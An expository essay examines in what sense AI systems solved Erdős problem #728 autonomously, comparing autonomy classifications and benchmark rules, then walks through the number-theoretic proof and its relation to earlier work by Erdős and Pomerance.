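In the strictest sense, a solution is autonomous only if nobody intervenes after entering the problem. A Google DeepMind team worked to this standard in February 2026, when it tried Aletheia on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that the team copied the problems unchanged from the First Proof file. A prompt written in advance then made the system check its own output and produce a finished document, so nobody had to reformat it.

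Even such a hands-off run can leave people with work to do afterwards. The team ran Aletheia with two underlying models and, for each problem, reported the answer that outside experts judged better. This gave six correct answers out of ten, while the separate runs had produced only four and five.

In a looser sense, work is autonomous if people contribute no mathematics. They can choose the problem, write prompts, ask follow-up questions and relay messages, but they cannot supply an idea or point out a mathematical error. Sothanaphan uses the word this way when he writes that a human observation behind the second attempt would have made the result "not autonomous".

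In the loosest sense, the work is autonomous if AI produced every step of the final argument, whatever people told it along the way. If someone told the model that one of its lemmas fails for the prime 2, the solution would still count if the model found the repair. Tao's announcement fits this sense best, since he mentioned the feedback and still called the work more or less autonomous.

Even specialists sometimes confuse these senses. Feng and colleagues describe a paper on eigenweights, certain constants in arithmetic geometry, as the product of AI "without any human intervention". But their own record of the work lists three human requests. Someone asked Aletheia about one family of cases and, after it gave a correct solution, asked about two more in turn. Aletheia supplied all the mathematics, but a person directed it from one family to the next.

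### The published schemes

Tao set up a community wiki to track what AI has contributed to Erdős problems. In a later post, Tao arranged the cases so far along a rough spectrum:

1. Completely autonomous AI solutions that are short and largely follow a standard technique.
2. AI-powered modifications of existing solutions, by humans or by AI, such as an upgrade from a partial solution to a full one.
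3. Complex interactions in which AI provides crucial calculations or proves key steps, leading to moderately complicated and novel solutions.
4. Difficult research papers that people write by mostly traditional means, with AI helping on secondary tasks such as code, references or pictures.

As a whole, #728 belongs in the first group, but the January 6 proof alone fits the second because GPT-5.2 Pro was upgrading its own partial solution. The groups also combine the amount of AI involvement with the difficulty of the result. Tao had noticed that the more AI did, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be. That was a fair summary of the cases in January, but it didn't allow for AI solving a hard problem alone.

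Google DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems uses four classes of results. A result is an "autonomous resolution" if the AI system Aletheia found the first correct solution, as far as Feng and colleagues can tell, and did so in a mathematically substantive way. A "partial AI solution" answers one of several questions in a problem. In an "independent rediscovery", Aletheia found a correct solution and people later found another in the literature. "Literature identification" means Aletheia found a published solution.

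The team lists #728 as an autonomous resolution. This is weak support, because one member of the team, Barreto, had operated the systems. The team's classes also reflect novelty more than autonomy. The team classed Problem 935 as a partial AI solution in January but as an independent rediscovery by March, although how Aletheia produced the answer had not changed. The team will have to reclassify #728 in the same way if somebody finds an old solution to it.

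The study's title calls the project "semi-autonomous", though the team describes some individual solutions as autonomous. People had to sort through about 200 candidate answers to find the good ones. A project that needed a lot of human work can therefore still produce an autonomous proof.

The same team's later paper separates the two questions. It proposes one scale for mathematical significance and another for autonomy, by analogy with the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The autonomy scale has three levels:

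- **H, primarily human.** People generate the core mathematical content. Any AI contribution is minor, such as a literature search, a basic calculation or a routine proof that the human author could have supplied.
- **C, human-AI collaboration.** Both sides contribute in an essential way.
- **A, essentially autonomous.** AI generates all the core mathematical content "without any essential human intervention". People remain responsible for the final paper.

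Feng and colleagues rated their own Erdős solutions Level A because people had only corrected minor inaccuracies. They also rated the eigenweights paper Level A, despite the follow-up requests. A paper that extended Aletheia's solution of Problem 1051 received Level C. For that paper, people stated and proved a first generalization, a model proposed a wider one without a rigorous proof, and people then widened it again and completed the proof.

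The team graded only its own results, but its criteria point to Level A for #728 if Barreto's account is right. The word "essential" in the criteria leaves some doubt, because the forum's choice of version was essential to solving the intended problem but was not part of the proof's mathematical content. If Barreto had supplied the disputed observation and the proof had depended on it, the right grade would have been C.

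To document such cases, Feng and colleagues propose a "human-AI interaction card", a short table that lists in order what people asked and what the AI system returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. For Levels C and A, they suggest publishing at least the exchanges that contain the essential new insights. For #728, that would include the missing transcript of January 5.

A scheme from outside mathematics gives the work nearly the opposite grade. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. From the least autonomous level to the most, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Barreto decided when each system ran and what it received, so his role was close to operator, the lowest level.

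| Test | Result for #728 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes after entering the problem | Not autonomous | Barreto's request on January 5 |
| People contribute no mathematics | Autonomous | Barreto's word that he passed on no observation |
| AI produces every step of the final argument | Autonomous | Whether any human idea ended up in the proof |
| Spectrum of AI solutions | Group 1, or group 2 for the January 6 proof alone | Whether the January 4 proof counts as an existing solution |
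| Classes in the study of 700 problems | Autonomous resolution | No known earlier solution |
| Levels H, C and A | Probably A | Whether choosing the version was an "essential" intervention |
| Role of the user | Operator, the lowest level | Barreto ran each system by hand |

Most of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. #728 does badly on tests of who controlled the process but well on tests of where the mathematics came from. The latter matter more for a claim about mathematical ability, so we can fairly call the proof autonomous in that sense, as long as we add that people had to correct the question halfway through.

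### Did the request to extend the proof contain mathematics?

On January 5, Barreto in effect told GPT-5.2 Pro that its proof covered the wrong version of the problem and asked whether it could cover the right one. If Bloom's website had carried the right version from the start, Barreto could have put it in the first prompt and would not have needed the second. His message therefore mostly corrected the question, and even under the strictest definition of autonomy, people may pose the question.

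The order of events may still have helped. Mathematicians often prove an easier version first and then look for a way to strengthen it, and the unclear wording led GPT-5.2 Pro along the same route by accident. Someone could test whether this mattered by giving the corrected statement to a fresh instance that has never seen the January 4 argument. Sothanaphan mentions no such run. Feng and colleagues warn that research problems are effectively "single use", because any system with internet access can look up a published solution. But GPT-5.2 Pro is older than the solution, so someone could still run this test with the model offline.

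Feedback can come from software instead of a person. In Aletheia, one component writes a solution, another looks for faults and a third revises, until a solution passes the check or the system reaches a preset limit. A simple program could likewise send the prompt "Can you prove something stronger?" after every success. That prompt would have been close to Barreto's message, but it would not have included the information that the goal was an arbitrary C, which concerns the question rather than the proof.

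### Does choosing one success from many attempts matter?

Price and Barreto had been trying models on batches of problems since December, and #728 became famous because the attempt on it succeeded. Singling it out afterwards added nothing to the proof, so it does not make the proof less autonomous, though it affects what we can infer about the AI systems from the proof.

Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that models achieve "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database that lists the success rate on Erdős problems as one to two percent. At those rates, someone who tries 100 problems has a 63% to 87% chance of solving at least one if the attempts are independent, so we should expect one success. Sothanaphan does not say how many problems the pair had tried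 before #728.

Choosing a problem can also take skill. Feng and colleagues write that successes are rare and that a good intuition for what AI can do may be important for finding them. A person who recognizes that a problem suits a model has contributed some judgement, but no step of the proof.

Somebody or something also has to pick out the correct answers. For #728, Lean did this automatically.

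### Does passing results by hand matter?

GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle belong to different companies, and Barreto passed the text from one to the other. A short program could have done this, since it required no understanding of mathematics. If he passed the argument on unchanged, his work here was clerical, and it would be odd to deny that the proof was autonomous just because a person did this step instead of a program.

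The same reasoning applies to other kinds of human help. If a fixed program could have done a person's job without knowing the problem, that job does not meaningfully count against autonomy. Such a program could copy text or start a fresh instance to check a proof. It could not have decided that the January 4 result was only partial, because that required interpreting the problem's history. It also could not rewrite GPT-5.2 Pro's argument to repair a step.

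### What a controlled test looks like

We can avoid many of these arguments by fixing the rules before the AI system starts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Erdős problems had become a central but informal benchmark for AI, and that Epoch AI, a research group, wanted to make it more rigorous. The paper behind the benchmark lists five faults in announced results. Four come from Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, and Adamczewski and Bloom added the last:

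1. **Reporting bias.** People announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
2. **Costs.** The number of attempts and the amount of computing often remain secret.
3. **Human scaffolding.** Skilled users may have steered the system to an unknown degree.
4. **Contamination.** Part of the solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data.
5. **Comparison across models.** Nobody has tried different models on the same problems under the same conditions.

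In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the published version of the lecture, Tao (2026) also complains that people confuse whether AI can do something with whether they want it to.

For the benchmark, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were still open on his website. He looked for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, without human guidance, and is limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can write and run code, use Lean and delegate work to copies of itself. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

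People still decide how to interpret a problem. Where a problem had several readings, Bloom picked the reading that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest one.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in Problem 74, which concerns infinite graphs, in 15 hours for $218. It proved the conjecture in Problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, in 16 hours for $247.

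These solutions meet the strictest definition of autonomy, and Bloom had picked the problems for their difficulty. The trade-off Tao described in January between AI involvement and difficulty had therefore weakened a good deal by September. Each attempt cost $300, so the two successes cost roughly $10,000 each when failed attempts are included.

The testers first applied the cost rule using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, because OpenAI had not published prices for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, so an attempt at a conjecture could cost well over $500. During this run the model also disproved the conjecture in Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. That attempt cost $405 at the true prices, so it did not count toward the score.

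The testers made further attempts outside the rules, with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved five conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It succeeded every time on Problems 74 and 126, in two of four attempts on Problem 1, and in one of three on each of Problems 548 and 571. Anyone who saw only the successful attempt on Problem 571 would greatly overestimate the model's reliability.

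According to the results page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. They do not raise any model's score, because the benchmark counts only attempts made under its own rules.

First Proof handles contamination differently, by using problems whose solutions are known but unpublished. In its second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten such problems, and expert referees graded the answers. Tao reports that seven of the problems had at least one answer that passed. Referees can also credit a good argument that a model fails to express in Lean, but they have to grade the answers from every new system themselves.

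### Which of the faults apply to #728

Reporting bias clearly applies, since Barreto and Price announced their successes but did not publish a list of everything they had tried. The criticism about costs also applies, because we do not know how many rounds of prompting or how much computing the proof took, although their ChatGPT subscriptions may have made each extra attempt almost free to them.

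Human scaffolding applies in part, because the forum's help is public but the operators' prompts are not. This is still more disclosure than some AI companies' announcements provide. Feng and colleagues note that when OpenAI published answers to the first round of First Proof, it acknowledged that people had guided the model but did not disclose how.

Contamination is harder to judge because GPT-5.2 Pro may have learned closely related arguments in training, even though nobody has found an earlier solution of #728. A controlled run would not have removed this doubt. Adamczewski and Bloom deal with contamination only by choosing open problems, and they accept that a solution to one may still recombine known techniques.

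No systematic comparison of models exists for #728 either. The closest is Aletheia's run in December 2025 on all the problems listed as open on Bloom's website. That list presumably included #728, which is not among the 13 problems for which Aletheia gave a meaningful correct answer. But the website's wording probably still allowed trivial solutions then, so Aletheia may never have been given the version that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved a month later.

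## Following the proof step by step

The January 6 proof turns a question about factorials into a question about the digits of one whole number, m. A counting argument then shows that some m has the right digits. The version Sothanaphan extracted from the simplified Lean file uses only elementary number theory and probability, and most of its lemmas take a few lines.

### From factorials to binomial coefficients

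The problem has three unknowns: a, b and n. The proof replaces them with two whole numbers, m and k, by setting

n = 2m, b = m, a = m + k.

The excess a + b − n then equals k, so k must lie between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Because k is tiny compared with m, the limits on a and b hold once m is large.

We now need (m + k)!m! to divide (2m)!k!. Multiplying and dividing by m! splits the quotient into two familiar pieces:

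(2m)!k! / ((m + k)!m!) = [(2m)! / (m!m!)] ÷ [(m + k)! / (m!k!)].

Both pieces in square brackets are binomial coefficients, written C(r, s) for r!/(s!(r − s)!). The problem therefore becomes:

C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m).

If m = 10 and k = 3, then n = 20, a = 13 and b = 10. The excess a + b − n is 3, which is about log n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. C(13, 3) = 286 divides C(20, 10) = 184,756, because 184,756 = 286 × 646.

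The divisibility fails for m = 4 and k = 2, because C(6, 2) = 15 does not divide C(8, 4) = 70. It fails even though the excess is again close to log n, since log 8 is about 2.1.

The substitution is specific to this problem but not surprising. The remark about (2n)! just before the question in the 1975 paper leads to the same values of a and b. It also brings in C(2m, m), the middle binomial coefficient, whose prime factors number theorists have long studied. The rearrangement that follows is routine algebra.

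### Kummer's theorem

One whole number divides another exactly when no prime occurs more often in the first than in the second. The "power of p" in a number is how many times the prime p occurs in its factorization. The power of 2 in 12 is 2, for instance, and the power of 2 in 11 is 0. In the two examples,

- 286 = 2 × 11 × 13, and 184,756 = 2² × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19;
- 15 = 3 × 5, and 70 = 2 × 5 × 7.

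The second division fails because 15 contains a 3 and 70 does not.

C(2m, m) is too large to factor directly when m has thousands of digits, but Ernst Kummer's theorem of 1852 gives the power of any prime p in it. That power is the number of carries when we add m to itself in base p. Digits in base p run from 0 to p − 1, and a place produces a carry when its two digits, plus any carry coming in, total at least p.

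For m = 10 and k = 3, the theorem gives the following.

| Prime | 10 in that base | Carries in 10 + 10 | Power needed for 286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1010 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | one digit, worth 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | one digit, worth 10 | 1 | 1 |

Every entry in the third column is at least as large as the one beside it, and no other prime divides 286. With m = 4, the obstacle is the prime 3. In base 3, 4 is written as 11, and doubling it gives 22 without a carry, so C(8, 4) has no factor 3.

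The reason behind the theorem is short. To find the power of p in m!, we count the multiples of p up to m, then count the multiples of p² once more, then those of p³, and so on. This is Legendre's formula:

power of p in m! = ⌊m/p⌋ + ⌊m/p²⌋ + ⌊m/p³⌋ + …,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The power of p in C(2m, m) is therefore the sum of the terms ⌊2m/pʲ⌋ − 2⌊m/pʲ⌋ for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each term is either 0 or 1. It is 1 when the remainder of m on division by pʲ is at least half of pʲ. But that remainder is just the number formed by the last j digits of m, and doubling it reaches pʲ exactly when the jth place produces a carry. Adding up the terms counts the carries.

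Kummer's theorem is a standard tool that Mathlib already contained, so Aristotle could cite it without proving it. *The distribution of greatest common divisors of binomial coefficients* (2026), a paper on a related question, describes carries as "a basic link between binomial coefficients and counting problems".

When m is added to itself in base p, any digit of at least p/2 produces a carry, whether or not the place before it does. So if m has many of these large digits, C(2m, m) contains many factors of p. The later steps rely mostly on this fact.

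### What the helping factor does

The other half of the comparison is the power of p in C(m + k, k), which we can write as

(m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) / k!.

The denominator k! is the factorial of the excess, the helping factor in Erdős's question. With m = 10 and k = 3, the fraction is 11 × 12 × 13 / 6. The 6 cancels the factor of 3 in the 12, which is essential because C(20, 10) is not divisible by 3. With m = 4 and k = 2, the fraction is 5 × 6 / 2, and the 2 cannot cancel the factor of 3 in the numerator.

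In general, k! removes nearly all the factors of p. To see this, look at the k consecutive numbers from m + 1 to m + k and set aside the one with the highest power of p. Call that power V. The numbers that remain contain, between them, no more factors of p than k! does. For any pʲ that divides the number set aside, a run of k consecutive numbers has at most one more multiple of pʲ than the run from 1 to k, and we have just taken one out. No higher power of p divides anything in the run. Legendre's formula then adds up these counts, and it follows that

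the power of p in C(m + k, k) is at most V.

With m = 22, k = 5 and p = 3, the run is 23, 24, 25, 26, 27. We set aside 27, which is 3³, so V is 3. The only other multiple of 3 is 24, and its single factor of 3 cancels with the one in 5! = 120. This leaves the three factors of 3 from 27, which matches C(27, 5) = 80,730 = 3³ × 2,990.

This lemma adapts a standard tool, Legendre's formula, to a run of numbers divided by a factorial. It also makes the size of the constant C stop mattering. Without the helping factor, the shortage of 2s limits the excess to a multiple of log n. Sothanaphan proves in an appendix that, for almost every m, the division then fails once k is clearly above 0.72 log m. With the helping factor, nearly all the 2s in the run cancel and at most V are left, where V is usually close to log k / log 2, a much smaller number.

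It is now enough to find an m for which, in every prime base p, doubling m produces at least V carries. This test is stricter than necessary. For m = 10, k = 3 and p = 3, V is 1 and there are no carries, yet the division works. The test rejects m = 10, but the proof needs only one suitable m at each large scale.

### Primes above 2k

For a prime larger than 2k, every m passes the test. The idea is easiest to see in decimal notation. A number slightly below a multiple of 1,000, such as 4,000 − 3 = 3,997, ends in large digits.

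The same thing happens in base p. Suppose pⱽ divides m + i for some i from 1 to k. Then m + i ends in V zeros. Subtracting i to get back to m turns the last zero into p − i and each of the other V − 1 zeros into p − 1. Since p is greater than 2k and i is at most k, p − i is greater than p/2. The last V digits of m are therefore all greater than p/2, so doubling m produces at least V carries. If p divides none of the numbers in the run, V is 0 and there is nothing to prove.

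In the example with m = 10 and k = 3, this covers 11 and 13. An example with V = 2 is p = 7, k = 3 and m = 47. The run includes 49 = 7², and 47 is written as 65 in base 7. Both digits are larger than 3.5, so there are two carries.

This step adapts a standard argument. For i = 1 the argument works for every prime, so m + 1 always divides C(2m, m). The quotients are the Catalan numbers. Pomerance, in *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (2015), had already extended the argument from m + 1 to a single number m + k, for primes of at least 2k. The proof of #728 applies the argument to every number in the run.

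The argument fails for smaller primes because i can be more than p/2. With m = 22 and k = 5, the run includes 27, which is 1000 in base 3. Subtracting 5 gives 211, so the three zeros become 2, 1 and 1, and only the 2 is large. Doubling 22 in base 3 produces only one carry, but the test requires three. C(27, 5) does have three factors of 3, so the original division fails too.

There are only a few primes up to 2k. If n is near one million and k is 14, they are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23.

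### How a small prime can fail

Let M be a very large number. Choose a constant c between C₁ and C₂, set k equal to c log M rounded down, and look for m among the M + 1 whole numbers from M to 2M.

For a prime p up to 2k, two things can go wrong. First, m may have too few large digits in base p, so that doubling it produces few carries. This happened with m = 4, which has no large digits in base 3. Second, some m + i may be divisible by an unusually high power of p, which makes V large. Sothanaphan calls this a spike, and the 27 in the run after 22 is an example. One of the three digits of 22 in base 3 is large, which is the average share, but the spike requires more carries than doubling 22 produces.

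The proof makes both failures precise.

**Too few large digits.** This step uses only the last L digits of m in base p, where L is 0.9 log M / log p rounded down. That is about nine tenths of its digits. In base 2, half of the possible digits are large, namely the digit 1. For odd p the share is (p − 1)/(2p), which is smallest in base 3, at one third. Multiplying L by this share gives μ, the average number of large digits among the last L. The number m is bad for p if fewer than μ/2 of these L digits are large.

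Let pᴶ be the largest power of p that is at most k. A run of k consecutive numbers always contains a multiple of pᴶ, so V is at least J for every m. If V spikes to J + t or more, where t is 10 log log M rounded up, m is bad for p.

An m that avoids both failures has at least μ/2 carries, and V is less than J + t. For the primes in question, μ/2 grows at least as fast as a constant times log M / log log M, while J + t grows only like log log M. So once M is large enough, μ/2 exceeds J + t, and m passes the test for p.

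The definitions of the two failures are choices specific to this problem, but their exact cutoffs can vary. The gap between log M / log log M and log log M is wide enough that the 10 in the definition of t, or the half in μ/2, could be a different number.

### Counting the failures

The remaining task is to show that the bad numbers do not fill the whole range from M to 2M.

The first step concerns the large digits. If we list all the whole numbers from 0 to pᴸ − 1, every string of L digits in base p appears exactly once. Picking a number from the list at random is therefore the same as picking each digit independently at random, so the number of large digits behaves like the number of heads in L tosses of a biased coin. The Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that such a count is far from its average. In the form used here, the chance that the count is at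 most half its average μ is no more than e^(−μ/8). The Lean file derives this bound from Markov's inequality, a simpler standard bound.

The numbers from M to 2M do not split evenly into blocks of length pᴸ, so the proof has to allow for the leftovers at the ends. This gives

numbers with too few large digits ≤ (M + 1)e^(−μ/8) + 2pᴸ.

The proof ignores the top tenth of the digits to keep pᴸ below M^0.9, which makes the leftover term negligible next to M. If the proof used every digit, the blocks would be about as long as the range itself, and the leftover term could outweigh everything else.

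Spikes require only a count of remainders. If p to the power J + t divides m + i, then m leaves one particular remainder on division by that power. Numbers with a given remainder form a residue class, and they are evenly spaced. At most (M + 1)/p^(J + t) + 2 of them lie between M and 2M. There are k possible values of i, so we multiply by k. Since p^(J + 1) is greater than k, the result simplifies to

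numbers with a spike ≤ (M + 1)/p^(t − 1) + 2k.

The allowance t makes this small even for p = 2, because 2^(10 log log M) is about (log M)^6.9. There are fewer than 2k primes to consider, and 2k is only a multiple of log M.

The last step applies the union bound. The number of m that are bad for at least one prime is at most the sum of the numbers that are bad for each prime. For large M, the failures of the first kind, summed over all primes up to 2k, total less than a third of M + 1, and the same is true of the spikes. Fewer than two thirds of the M + 1 integers from M to 2M are therefore bad, so some m in that range is good for every prime up to 2k. The larger primes don't need to be checked, so C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m) for this m.

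The last step is to check the size of the excess, k. Since m lies between M and 2M, log n differs from log M by less than 1.4, so k / log n approaches c as M grows. Because c is strictly between C₁ and C₂, k lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n once M is large enough. Repeating the argument with ever larger M gives infinitely many solutions.

The Chernoff bound, the count of residue classes and the union bound are all standard tools. The overall approach, the probabilistic method, is also standard. It proves that an object exists by showing that a random choice has a positive chance of working. Erdős did the most to develop it. The method does not construct m, but its proof that a suitable m exists is as certain as any other proof.

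The union bound also avoids a serious difficulty. The digits of m in base 2 and in base 3 describe the same number, and mathematicians have little control over how they are related, so a proof that assumed they were independent would have a gap. Adding up the failures does not require independence, but it helps only when failures are rare. Pomerance describes a problem of Ronald Graham's, with a $1,000 prize, that is hard for this reason. The problem is whether there are infinitely many m for which C(2m, m) is not divisible by 3, 5 or 7, as is the case for m = 10. Each of the three conditions holds for very few numbers, so adding up the failures cannot show whether all three ever hold together.

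### The bounds with actual numbers

The phrase "for large M" does not specify how large M has to be. Suppose log M is 10,000, so M has 4,343 digits, and let c = 1. Then k is 10,000 and t is 93, and there are 2,262 primes up to 2k. The table gives the bounds for the two smallest and the largest of these primes.

| Prime | Digits examined (L) | Average number of large digits (μ) | Carries in a good m, at least | V in a good m, below |
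|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12,984 | 6,492 | 3,246 | 106 |
| 3 | 8,192 | 2,731 | 1,366 | 101 |
| 19,997 | 908 | 454 | 227 | 93 |

The largest prime is the tightest case, because a number has fewer digits in a larger base. Even there, the guaranteed carries are more than double the most the test can require. By the Chernoff bound, the chance of too few large digits in base 19,997 is at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. Multiplying by 2,262 gives about 5 × 10⁻²², and the spikes and leftovers add almost nothing. Fewer than one number in 10²¹ between M and 2M is therefore bad, so nearly every m at this scale solves the problem.

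The same bounds prove nothing about numbers of everyday size. When M is one million and c is again 1, t is 27, but a good m is guaranteed only 5 carries in base 2. Direct calculation nevertheless finds solutions as small as m = 10. The proof doesn't need to cover such small cases, because the corrected problem concerns large n.

### Tao's strengthening

The excess has to be of order log n only because the problem is stated that way. The counting also works for larger excesses, up to Tao's limit of exp(c√(log n)), if c is small enough.

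The constraint comes from the first kind of failure. Summed over all primes up to 2k, the Chernoff bounds must still come to much less than 1. Raising k makes this harder in two ways. There are more primes to add up, roughly k of them, and the largest ones have fewer digits to work with, since a number near M has only about log M / log k digits in a base near k. The sum is therefore at most about

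k × exp(−constant × log M / log k).

This tends to zero as long as log k is smaller than a constant times log M / log k, that is, when (log k)² is smaller than a constant times log M. Taking square roots gives Tao's range. The allowance for spikes, t, also has to change. Sothanaphan later drew a general theorem from the proof that also covers Problems 729 and 401, and there t is of order √(log M) instead of log log M.

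To see how much wider this range is, let log n be 10,000. Its square root is 100, and exp(0.8 × 100) is about 5 × 10³⁴. Pomerance (2026) obtained the constant 0.8 for almost all m by similar means in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*. Sothanaphan's appendix on sharper constants allows any c below √(log 2), about 0.833.

To get there, the appendix counts carries more exactly than the January 6 proof does. That proof counts only digits that always produce a carry. In base 3 this means the digit 2, which makes up a third of all digits. But the digit 1 also produces a carry when it receives a carry from the previous place. If we include these cases, about half of all places produce a carry, for every prime.

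A rough calculation suggests why √(log 2) might be the limit for typical m. Let k be exp(c√(log m)) and consider the primes slightly larger than k. Written in base p for such a prime p, m has about √(log m)/c digits. The chance that none of them produces a carry when m is added to itself is about one half to that power, or exp(−(log 2/c)√(log m)). There are roughly exp(c√(log m)) such primes. If c² is greater than log 2, the number of primes times this chance grows with m, so we should expect at least one of them to divide C(m + k, k) but not C(2m, m). Sothanaphan presents this as a heuristic, since it treats different bases as independent. Pomerance proved a much weaker result, that if the division works for almost all m, then k must grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of m.

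## Searching for earlier solutions and comparing the argument with them

Nobody has found a solution to #728 from before January 2026. Several earlier papers come close, and the closest, Pomerance's from 2015, needs only one short lemma to give the result.

### How people searched

An AI-assisted search in December 2025 found nothing significant, but it was poorly targeted because the forum did not agree on the intended problem until January. After the second proof, KoishiChan looked for a paper that resolved the corrected version but found none. Tao then did a bibliographic search and found more papers about C(2m, m), the middle binomial coefficient in the proof.

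KoishiChan's record on other problems makes this failure informative, although some of that record may have depended on AI. Feng and colleagues write that their team corrected the claim about #333, and they identify KoishiChan's forum post as the correction. So KoishiChan probably belonged to the Google DeepMind team or worked with it. The team already knew the answer to #333 from Aletheia's run in December. That run found no published solution to #728.

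One earlier paper proving a result is enough to refute the claim that it is new, but a failed search shows only that no such paper is in the places people looked. Sothanaphan accepts that nobody can rule out an earlier solution.

Mathematics is especially hard to search because one theorem can take many forms. If N = a + b and k is the excess a + b − n, then a!b! divides n!k! exactly when C(N, k) divides C(N, a). In the earlier example with n = 20, a = 13 and b = 10, this means that 1,771 divides 1,144,066, and the quotient is again 646. Someone could have proved the theorem in this form without mentioning Erdős, or proved a more general theorem without noticing this case.

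Both kinds of oversight have happened with other Erdős problems. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Marshall Hall gave a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

Pomerance's reaction may be the best evidence that no earlier solution to #728 exists. He had written about this binomial coefficient and knew the literature on it. When forum participants asked him about the AI proof, he explained how to adapt his own method and did not point them to an earlier paper containing the result.

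### Erdős's problem of 1968

The oldest close relative is a problem that Erdős published in *Elemente der Mathematik*, a Swiss journal, in 1968. It contains his logarithmic limit on the excess when a!b! divides n! without a helping factor. According to Sothanaphan, the published solutions also show that, for a small enough constant C and k equal to C log m rounded down, the product

(m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k)

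divides C(2m, m) for almost all m. "Almost all" means that the share of exceptions among the numbers up to x tends to zero as x grows.

This product is k! times C(m + k, k). If the product divides C(2m, m), then so does C(m + k, k), as #728 requires. So the 1968 solutions answer #728 for small C, the case that the AI systems proved on January 4. If the forum had accepted that version as the intended problem, the AI solution would have been a rediscovery of a result that had been in print for over fifty years.

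The 1968 result does not extend to large C because the product still contains all the small prime factors that dividing by k! would remove. For example, with m = 10 and k = 3, the product is 1,716, which does not divide the binomial coefficient C(20, 10), but C(13, 3) = 286 does.

### The 1975 paper

Erdős, Graham, Ruzsa and Straus asked the question in a paper mainly about the prime factors of C(2n, n). They studied how small primes contribute high powers and how, for some n, particular primes do not divide C(2n, n) at all. For example, they proved that for any two odd primes, there are infinitely many n for which neither prime divides C(2n, n).

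They also studied how many carries occur when a number is added to itself. Pomerance cites one of their theorems as a step towards showing that, for nearly all numbers, about half the digits produce a carry in every small prime base. The AI proof needs carries from far fewer than half the digits. So they knew the kind of digit counting that the solution uses, but they left the question open for large C. Sothanaphan's write-up uses none of their specific results.

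### Pomerance's paper of 2015

Pomerance asked what he called a "naive question": since n + 1 always divides C(2n, n), is there any other k for which n + k always does? He showed that no other k works for every n, but that for each fixed positive k, n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost all n.

His proof follows nearly the same plan as the January 6 proof. In the table, D is the number of base-p digits in a number of the size considered.

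| Step | Pomerance, 2015 | The January 6 proof |
|---|---|---|
| What has to divide the middle coefficient | n + k | C(m + k, k) |
| Size of k | Fixed | c log M |
| Primes that need no counting | At least 2k | Above 2k |
| First way a small prime can fail | At most D/(5 log D) carries | Fewer than half the average number of large digits |
| Second way | More than D/(5 log D) factors of p in n + k | A spike somewhere in the run from m + 1 to m + k |
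| How the failures are combined | Added up over the small primes | Added up over the small primes |

The details of the counting differ. Pomerance bounds the number of digit strings with few large digits with a crude direct estimate, while the AI proof uses the Chernoff bound.

Sothanaphan names two more important differences. The AI proof lets k grow like log n, and its divisor is a binomial coefficient instead of the single number n + k.

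The first of these is smaller than it looks. After his proof, Pomerance remarked that it was not difficult to replace n + k with the whole product (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + k). He added that k could tend to infinity as long as it did not grow too quickly. He did not give a rate, but his estimates allow us to work one out. They show that, among the numbers up to x, the share with too few carries in some prime base below 2k is at most

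6k² / x^(1/(5 log 2k)).

If k is c log x, this tends to zero for every constant c, because the power of x grows faster than any power of log x. His estimate for the second kind of failure still works if we apply it to each of the k numbers in the run. When log x and k are both 10,000, the two kinds of failure together affect fewer than one number in 10⁷⁶.

It follows that, for almost all n, every prime p occurs in C(2n, n) at least as often as in any single number from n + 1 to n + k. To solve #728, we also need to show that p occurs in C(n + k, k) no more often than in one of those numbers. The AI proof does this in its lemma about the helping factor, which shows that dividing the product of those numbers by k! removes nearly all the factors of p. Together with the 2015 estimates, this lemma proves #728 for every C.

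That lemma is not in the 2015 paper. The remark about growing k concerns the full product, which stops dividing C(2n, n) for typical n once k exceeds about 0.72 log n. A reader who followed the remark literally would therefore have reached a version of the 1968 result. To reach #728, they would also have needed to think of dividing by k!.

### Other work on the same coefficient

The remaining papers are less closely related. Ford and Konyagin (2019) proved in *Divisibility of the Central Binomial Coefficient (2n n)* that, for every fixed positive integer k, n^k divides C(2n, n) for a positive share of all n. For k = 1, the share is slightly more than one in eleven. Pomerance had conjectured in 2015 that this share was positive.

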